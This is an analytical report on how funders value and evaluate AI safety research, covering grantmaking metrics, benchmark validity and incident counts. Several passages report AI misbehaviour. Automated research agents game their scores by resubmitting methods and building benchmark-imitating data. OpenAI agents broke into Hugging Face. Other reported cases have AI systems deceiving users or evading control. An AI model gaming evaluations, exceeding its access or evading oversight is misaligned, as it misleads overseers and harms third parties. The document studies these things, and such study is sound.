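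A funder also couldn't achieve the 29,000 rate with $1m, because spending that much would take about 190 socials and the organisers would soon run out of new professors to invite. The workshop has diminishing returns too. CAIS estimated that a version with $75,000 less prize money would still produce 250 of the 360 QARYs, so the last $75,000 buys 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1m. That is less than half the workshop's average. A funder deciding whether to enlarge a programme needs this marginal rate.

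### How far to trust the inputs

CAIS describes most of its assumptions as first-pass guesses, made after brief thought and then adjusted for consistency. The Atlas organisers were too busy to discuss the assumptions about their programme, so CAIS leaned towards optimism where it was very unsure. The models also count only technical safety research, whereas Atlas was mainly about rationality. CAIS had a stake in the comparison because it ran some of the programmes, although its own summer course scored only 19.

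The relevance weights matter most. CAIS acknowledges that two plausible views of which topics are relevant could change a programme's result by a factor of 1,000. One commenter asked which inputs were CAIS's own opinions and which came from evidence such as feedback surveys. The lack of this information is a serious gap, because a funder who disagrees with an input should be more willing to replace an opinion than a measurement.

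Estimates that are too low as often as too high will still mislead a funder who picks from the top of a ranking. Suppose 100 proposals are equally good, and the estimates typically miss by a factor of three in either direction. The best-looking proposal will then appear about 16 times as good as it is. The funder can correct for this by moving each estimate towards the average, and moving it further when the evidence is weaker. If the errors are as large as the real differences between programmes, every ratio shrinks to its square root, and the 6,000-fold gap becomes about 80-fold. The social would still rank higher, but other considerations could outweigh a gap of that size.

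CAIS intends the models only to support decisions, and says a programme with a low score may still deserve a place in a portfolio. The models leave out interactions between programmes, for example when a student group trains people who later enter a prize competition. They also assign no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists. Most importantly, a QARY measures input, so it cannot show whether the work made anyone safer. The ONS's "inputs = outputs" convention for defence has the same limitation.

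### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Another approach starts with the problem a programme addresses. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* sets out the best-known version. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It asks how much harm a problem does (importance), how little attention it gets (neglectedness) and whether more money could lead to progress (tractability). In one common version, these multiply:

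benefit per dollar = value of solving the problem × share solved by 1% more resources × percentage that a dollar adds to resources.

A $1m grant increases resources by 10% in a field that spends $10m a year, but by 0.1% in a field that spends $1bn. If the two fields' problems are equally important and tractable, the grant does 100 times as much good in the smaller field. Coefficient Giving gives the example of cancer, which kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research funding.

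The formula needs all three factors (importance, neglectedness and tractability), and tractability is the hardest to estimate. Coefficient Giving now gives tractability somewhat less weight than before, and importance significantly more, because causes that looked hopeless sometimes became tractable a few years later. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them is a worse mistake than misjudging tractability. With five points for each factor, a huge and neglected problem that nobody can do anything about would score 10 out of 15 rather than zero. A field may also be neglected because earlier funders looked at it and found nothing worth funding.

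These scores are more useful for choosing a field than for choosing a grant. If two teams want to study deception in AI systems, their proposals get the same scores for importance and neglectedness, so the funder still has to judge which team is more likely to succeed.

### Cost per unit of existential risk removed

A more direct measure is the cost of lowering existential risk by one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points. Funders could use it to compare a research grant with a lobbying campaign. CAIS preferred QARYs because the direct measure requires strong assumptions about how research changes the final outcome.

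Suppose a $1m project has a 20% chance of producing a method that works. If the method works, there is a 10% chance that AI companies will adopt it, and adoption would lower the risk by one basis point. The expected reduction is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 basis points, at a cost of $50m per basis point. If each of the three guesses is three times too high, the true cost is 27 times as much, or $1.35bn per basis point.

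Either figure would justify government funding, because at $10m per life, cutting extinction risk by one basis point is worth $340bn to 340 million Americans. But a funder also has to choose between applicants, and a rival project that appears to cost $200m per basis point could be much better or much worse than this one.

Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* describes a similar series of guesses about a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. Staff estimated the chances that regulators would validate the scanner, use it and get lead out of the paint market. They expected the project to cut the world's burden of lead poisoning by 0.16% and save about 23,000 years of healthy life for $350,000. That is about $15 per healthy year, below the foundation's limit of roughly $50. The early steps are as speculative as those in the AI example, but researchers have measured the harm that lead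 does, which they cannot do for an AI catastrophe that has not happened.

### Accepting many failures for a few large successes

If most of the benefit comes from a few grants, a funder can do well even if many of its grants fail. In an example from Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, one $1m grant is certain to prevent 500 deaths, and another has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so the foundation regards them as equally promising. It cites past successes such as Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which the March of Dimes charity funded despite scientists' doubts.

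In the most successful venture capital funds, about 20% of deals produce 90% of the returns and 40% lose money, according to *High Risk, High Reward Philanthropy*. But these are the funds that did best, and the polio vaccine is famous because it worked. A fair test of risky grantmaking would also need to include the grants that achieved nothing. Coefficient Giving lists some of its disappointments, including advocacy for pandemic preparedness after Covid-19, which mostly failed to win the proposed funding.

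The approach works only if each grant has a realistic chance of success and there are enough grants for luck to even out. If each of 20 grants has a 10% chance of a large success, there is a 12% chance that all of them fail. If the true chance is only 5%, all of them fail 36% of the time. A funder with 20 failures could therefore have been unlucky or too optimistic, and would struggle to tell which. An investor learns what a company was worth when somebody buys it, but a funder of AI safety may never get an equivalent price, even for its best grant.

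Open Philanthropy conceded in 2016 that such grants might make it look overconfident and poorly informed, and argued that some of the best philanthropy is bound to look that way. This is plausible, but it also means outsiders cannot easily tell whether a funder is being bold or careless.

### Panels, staff and regrantors

All these methods depend on expert judgement, which funders organise in different ways. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, uses a formal competition called the Alignment Project. The institute's *How to apply* lists the criteria as whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving their proposals with an assigned expert. A panel that excludes these experts then assesses the proposals. The institute normally pays successful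 teams monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones.

More than 800 applicants competed in the first round and 101 were shortlisted, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The 60 winners shared £27m, an average of £450,000 each. The institute has since closed applications and thinks a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, according to its *The Alignment Project*.

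Written criteria help applicants see what to aim for and make favouritism harder. But these five do not include an estimate of how much risk a project would remove, or whether it would go ahead without the grant. For its separate Challenge Fund, the AI Security Institute says it does seek research that would not otherwise happen. Panels are also less consistent than one would expect from their procedures. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees, and each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

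Coefficient Giving relies more on trusted staff and does not require consensus, which it thinks would filter out unusual ideas. It looks for clear goals and strong track records, and asks staff to forecast how likely a grant is to succeed. It says its cost-effectiveness methods are most developed for global health, and it may skip a full analysis when a grant is hard to model.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and expects to pass $1bn in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Staff took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10m for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160m, went to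 Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

Speed matters if AI is advancing quickly. At CAIS's discount rate of 20% a year, a three-month delay reduces a research grant's value by about 5%. Three months of careful investigation is therefore worthwhile if it improves the expected benefit by more than 5%, which seems easy to achieve when programmes may differ tenfold. The better argument for speed is that staff time is scarce. Coefficient Giving calls it the main limit on its work, and staff who spend three months on one application have less time for others.

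In regranting, a funder gives several people their own budgets and lets each decide alone which grants to make. On Manifund, a public platform for such grants, a decision can take only days. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) counts 234 Manifund grants in 2025, worth about $6m in total, or roughly $26,000 on average. Regrantors can back people whom a large foundation would miss, but they may also favour their friends.

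Letting regrantors make funding decisions independently is dangerous when a project could do harm, for example by speeding up AI development. Suppose ten regrantors consider such a project, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Requiring at least two of them to agree would cut this to 26%. This requirement is worth much more when a bad grant could make an AI system more dangerous than when it could only waste money.

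The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, tries to combine independent views without giving any one person the final say. In its "S-process", several recommenders estimate how valuable each further dollar would be to each applicant, and software uses their estimates to suggest grants. A new fund, Lightcone Commons, plans to run a less time-consuming version four times a year. The software can combine opinions fairly, but if the recommenders share a mistaken view of which research matters, its suggestions will reflect that mistake.

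### The comparison with global health charities

Some of the charities recommended by GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, save a life for about $5,000. Jones valued an American life at $10m, 2,000 times as much. Critics conclude that money for AI safety would do far more good in global health.

The American government uses the $10m figure to decide whether a programme is worth more to Americans than it costs. The $5,000 is the price of an alternative open to a donor who cares equally about people everywhere. Residents value the flood sirens at more than the £1m they cost per death averted, so the region should buy them, even though £1m given to the best health charities might save more than 200 people. Rejecting government spending on AI safety because health charities can save lives for less would also mean rejecting most flood defences and road safety schemes in rich countries.

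A donor choosing between the two causes cannot use that reply. If saving a life still cost $5,000 at that scale, $10bn would save 2 million lives. To save as many of the world's 8.2 billion people on average, $10bn of AI safety work would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 4,100. The American government's test requires only 1 in 340,000, so the donor's is about 80 times as strict. The government would spend about 2,000 times as much per life saved, but the donor counts everyone in the world, about 24 times as many people as live in the United States.

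Other considerations could change the donor's threshold substantially. Health charities would run out of their cheapest opportunities well before they had spent $10bn, which would raise the cost of saving a life. A donor who also counts future generations would accept a much smaller cut in extinction risk. However, the health estimates draw on trials and death records, while any estimate of how much a safety grant reduces risk rests on judgement. GiveWell (2026) warns that even its own figures depend on difficult judgements, such as whether a programme will work as well in practice as it did in a study.

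Coefficient Giving divides its money among several approaches to doing good, each based on a different worldview, rather than using a single estimate to choose between causes. In 2026 it is increasing its giving to both global health and AI safety.

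## Judging whether AI safety research has worked

A funder of AI safety research can look back at what its money produced. The money pays researchers, who write papers. Some papers describe methods for making AI systems safer, and AI companies adopt some of those methods. If the methods work, the systems fail less often in use, and the risk of a catastrophe may fall too.

Suppose a funder spends $10m. The table gives an invented result for each step.

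| Step | Number | Cost of each | Evidence a funder could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 60 | $167,000 | Publication and citation counts |
| Methods that work in their authors' tests | 12 | $833,000 | Benchmark scores, replication |
| Methods that a company adopts | 2 | $5m | Whatever companies publish |
| Methods that reduce failures in use | 1 | $10m | Incident reports, company records |
| Fall in catastrophe risk | unknown | unknown | Expert judgement |

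Many AI safety papers propose no safety method. A method may work only on the model it was tested on, or slow a product down so much that no company wants it. A company may also have been about to invent the same method, in which case the grant that funded the research deserves little credit. Counting papers would make a funder that got 120 papers and no adopted method for $10m look twice as productive as one that got 60 papers and an adopted method for the same amount.

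### Papers and citations

In *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, counts about 45,000 articles related to AI safety published between 2018 and 2023. Even under ETO's very broad definition of safety, these articles made up only about 2% of AI research, although their yearly number had roughly quadrupled.

Other counts give different shares. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) drew on 1,178 safety and reliability papers out of 9,439 on generative AI, or 12%. In a count that used a language model to classify papers by title and abstract, safety papers rose from 0.3% of those accepted at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) in 2019 to 6.1% in 2025. These figures are compatible because each count defines safety differently and compares it with a different body of research.

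Conference counts miss reports, blog posts and workshop papers, where much safety work appears. The Emerging Technology Observatory's counts leave out articles published only in Chinese, and outsiders cannot count AI companies' unpublished research. Paper counts also rise when researchers split one result into several papers.

Citations show at least that somebody noticed the work. ETO finds that AI safety articles average 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. But 99 papers with ten citations each and one with 1,810 would also average 28. Citation counts also include critics who refute a paper, and they can miss engineers who build its method into a product.

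### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks used to score AI models. If a new model scores higher on a truthfulness benchmark, safety researchers may have improved it, or it may know more. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two explanations in *Safetywashing*. Most of the team worked at CAIS, which also published the QARY models.

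They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. A statistical method called principal component analysis found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed:

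correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the five most capable models, in order, rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 0.8.

In every row below, a higher score on the benchmark means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a safer model does | Correlation with capability |
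|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests in disguise | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

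QuALITY is in the table because researchers used it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general ability and computing power. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

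In effect, they were checking for deadweight, the improvement that would have happened anyway. Their result means that a rising TruthfulQA score is weak evidence that safety research caused the rise, though truthfulness may still be important. It also complicates the QARY, which uses adversarial robustness as its standard of relevance. One older robustness test had a correlation of 0.82 with capability, while the jailbreak tests correlated negatively with it, so two research years on "robustness" could differ greatly in value.

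With 26 models, the correlations are rough. A measured correlation of 0.40, which Ren and colleagues used as the upper limit for "low", could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. The companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, in which case safety research deserves some credit for the high scores.

The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of topic. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she predicts a 70% chance of rain. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% and is right half the time gets 0.25, while one who says 99% and is right 99% of the time gets 0.01. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the second scores better only because she knows more. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation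 with accuracy of 0.96 for the Brier score, but only 0.20 for a measure of calibration alone.

These results cover models from 2024 and earlier, and Ren and colleagues advised researchers to repeat such checks as training methods change. They also asked anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability. Checking today's strongest models would take extra testing. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) finds that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but few do so for responsible AI benchmarks.

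### Automated researchers with a fixed target

Testing the same model before and after applying a safety method rules out model size as the reason for a better score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made this comparison in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, with AI agents as the researchers. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and leaks of private information.

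For each fault, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each method for about 30 minutes on one processor. They shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours. Each benchmark score was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

(score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

Raising a score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the shares of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks for each fault using a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and then takes a root. A method that closes 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore gets zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%.

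The researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability and kept one benchmark for each fault hidden from the agents. The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The methods they selected for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%.

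Productivity is easy to calculate in this experiment because the target is fixed and every method gets a score. Five agents at $4 an hour cost $960 for 48 hours. They tried roughly 150 methods per fault, so each method cost about $6, excluding processors. A human idea, at $150 an hour, cost up to $1,200.

The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from failed attempts. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is, as does picking grants from the top of a ranking. With a random error of 5 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 13 points better than it was, and the best of four human ideas at most about 5 points better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine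 those methods.

Goodhart's law applied even with these safeguards. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten others, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark. None of the attempts became a reported result.

These scores cannot show how much the risk of catastrophe fell. Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had benchmarks, and they note that new or rare faults may have none. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Suppose the ten faults account for a tenth of the catastrophe risk, and companies adopt fixes that halve the risk from these faults. The total risk falls by 5%. If the faults account for only a hundredth, it falls by 0.5%, even though the benchmark scores are the same.

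Some safety research has no reliable score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents working on such problems could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then trust an unsafe system, while a count of completed studies would show high productivity.

### More code, but few more releases

In software development, a large rise in output at one stage has already led to a much smaller rise at the next. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI coding tools. They compared each with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, when the tools were less widespread.

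| Measure of output | Level after adopting all the tools (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote about 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

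The explanation Demirer and colleagues prefer is that people still have to do some of the work, such as reviewing code. A simplified version of their model combines the output of AI (X) with human effort (H):

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent of −3 follows from their estimate that the elasticity of substitution is 0.25, which means AI output is a poor replacement for human effort at the next stage. The equal weights are only for illustration. If X and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling X raises output by 21%, and multiplying X by ten raises output by 26%. Even unlimited X cannot raise output by more than about 26% unless people also do more.

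Safety research may face a similar limit, because somebody has to check each promising method and fit it into a product. Chen and colleagues measured the supply of methods, which is closer to commits than to releases. But the 0.25 figure comes from software, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply elsewhere. A safety method also doesn't need its own customers, because if a company builds it into a popular model, it reaches every user of that model.

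Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on a safety audit covering the ten faults. The released version scored 72% after Anthropic's full safety training. This suggests that automated research could help with commercial models, but it does not measure how often companies adopt such methods.

Outsiders have little information about which safety methods AI companies adopt. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on how much they disclose about their models, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). An outside safety team may therefore never learn whether a company used its method, tried and rejected it, or had already invented something similar.

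### What the incidents of 2026 can show

If safety methods work, AI systems should cause fewer failures for a given amount of use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. But the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = amount of use × failures per use × share of failures reported.

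The 55% rise is therefore compatible with systems becoming safer or more dangerous.

| Use of AI | Share of failures reported | Implied change in failures per use |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Stays the same | −22% |
| Doubles | Rises by half | −48% |
| Rises by a fifth | Falls by a fifth | +62% |

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters an incident must pass to enter a database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record the incident and report it, and the report must then be picked up by the database and judged relevant. If 70% of incidents pass each filter, 12% reach the database. Raising the pass rate at one filter to 90% would then increase the count by 29%, even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

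Editors' choices also affect the count. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Some concern much older events, such as a wrongful arrest in 2021. There is a cluster of entries about Kosovo partly because he searched for earlier cases there, and he warns against treating such clusters as evidence of how often harm occurs. Totals for past years also change. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* gives 346 incidents for 2025, 16 fewer than Stanford HAI. A separate OECD monitor counted 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

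Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 became public only because someone chose to disclose them. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that Californian officials said this did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, September 2026) reported that OpenAI was introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems. If staff use it, the company may record more incidents next year even if its systems improve. More testing would have the same effect, because agents would have more chances to misbehave and researchers more chances to notice.

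User reports have similar problems. The Loss of Control Observatory, which has UK government backing, recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026 in which AI systems appeared to deceive users or evade their control. That was almost twice the June figure, according to Eastern Eye. The project relies on posts on X, most of them by programmers, according to *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* on the Croatian news site Dalmacija Danas. The number of posts could double within a month because a new coding agent became popular or because AI systems behaved worse.

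*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes that analysts correct incident counts by dividing them by an estimate of use, allowing for delays in reporting, and using Google search trends to detect surges in public attention. This is much better than comparing raw totals, although companies hold most of the data on use. The corrected counts still would not capture successes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that people seldom report cases where a safeguard works, and a good safety method mostly produces such cases.

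Single incidents are more informative than totals. One confirmed case is enough to show that agents can leave a test and attack a real company, and a thorough investigation can reveal why. For this reason, GovAI wants companies to report near misses and independent investigators to examine the serious ones.

Even a complete and accurate record of ordinary AI failures would be only a surrogate for the risk of catastrophe, and the link between the two is uncertain. The number of invented quotations in court filings could fall without any change in the risk of losing control of an AI system. As with nuclear terrorism, ten years without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence that prevention had worked, since halving the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% would raise the chance of ten such years only from about 90% to 95%.

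### Reviewing grants, careers and forecasts

Funders can still check the earlier steps, most simply by comparing what grantees promised with what they delivered. In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere reviewed 23 grants this way, all made in 2018 and 2019 by the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund. He judged that about half had gone as well as expected or better, and found too little information to assess roughly a quarter. A review like this can identify projects that produced nothing, but grantees who deliver what they promised may still have studied the wrong problem.

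Training programmes often report how many of their graduates now work in AI safety. Suppose a programme has 100 graduates, 60 answer its survey, and 48 of those (80%) work in the field. If only 12 of the 40 non-respondents work in the field, the true share is 60%. The programme should also find out what happened to applicants it narrowly rejected. If 50% of them entered the field anyway, the programme can claim about ten extra researchers, rather than 48. That number still measures only an input, and somebody would have to examine the researchers' work to assess what they produced.

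Independent replication tests whether a finding is real. In 2015, a large team repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Replication can be much cheaper in AI. Training each of Chen and colleagues' ten winning methods three more times would take about 15 hours on one processor, plus testing time. A funder could easily pay another team to do this with benchmarks the first team did not choose.

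Funders can use forecasts to check their own judgement. Suppose a grantmaker gives each of 20 grants a 70% chance of producing a working method, and nine succeed. She expected 14, with a standard deviation of about two, so she was probably too optimistic. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reported in 2022 that its staff's forecasts about grants were fairly well calibrated overall, but their average Brier score was about 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. The staff judged their uncertainty fairly well but were not very good at telling which grants would succeed. Like the forecasting tournaments, such checks cannot test estimates of the effect on catastrophe risk.

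### Using indicators to decide what to fund

Funders have to judge research somehow, and without these indicators they may rely on reputation. An indicator can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose ten of 100 methods would reduce failures in use. Nine of those ten pass a benchmark, but so do 27 of the 90 that would not help. Of the 36 methods that pass, 25% work, compared with 10% of all the methods. Of the 64 that fail, only one works. The results are therefore a good reason to drop the methods that fail, but they justify little more than further testing of those that pass.

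The main objection to indicators is that they change what researchers do. Ren and colleagues think some applicants describe work on general ability as safety research because grantmakers pay for safety. Money may also move towards faults that already have benchmarks. The reviewers of Britain's productivity statistics had the same worry about adjusting for diabetes alone. A team that discovers a new kind of AI failure would make the figures look worse at first, because nobody had counted those failures before.

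This objection is strongest when funding depends on a single score. It is weaker when a funder uses different evidence for different kinds of work: replication for a training method, an investigation for a failure in use, and expert review for a theory that can't be tested yet. A funder should also set aside money for new benchmarks, since the automated researchers could work only on faults that people already knew how to measure.
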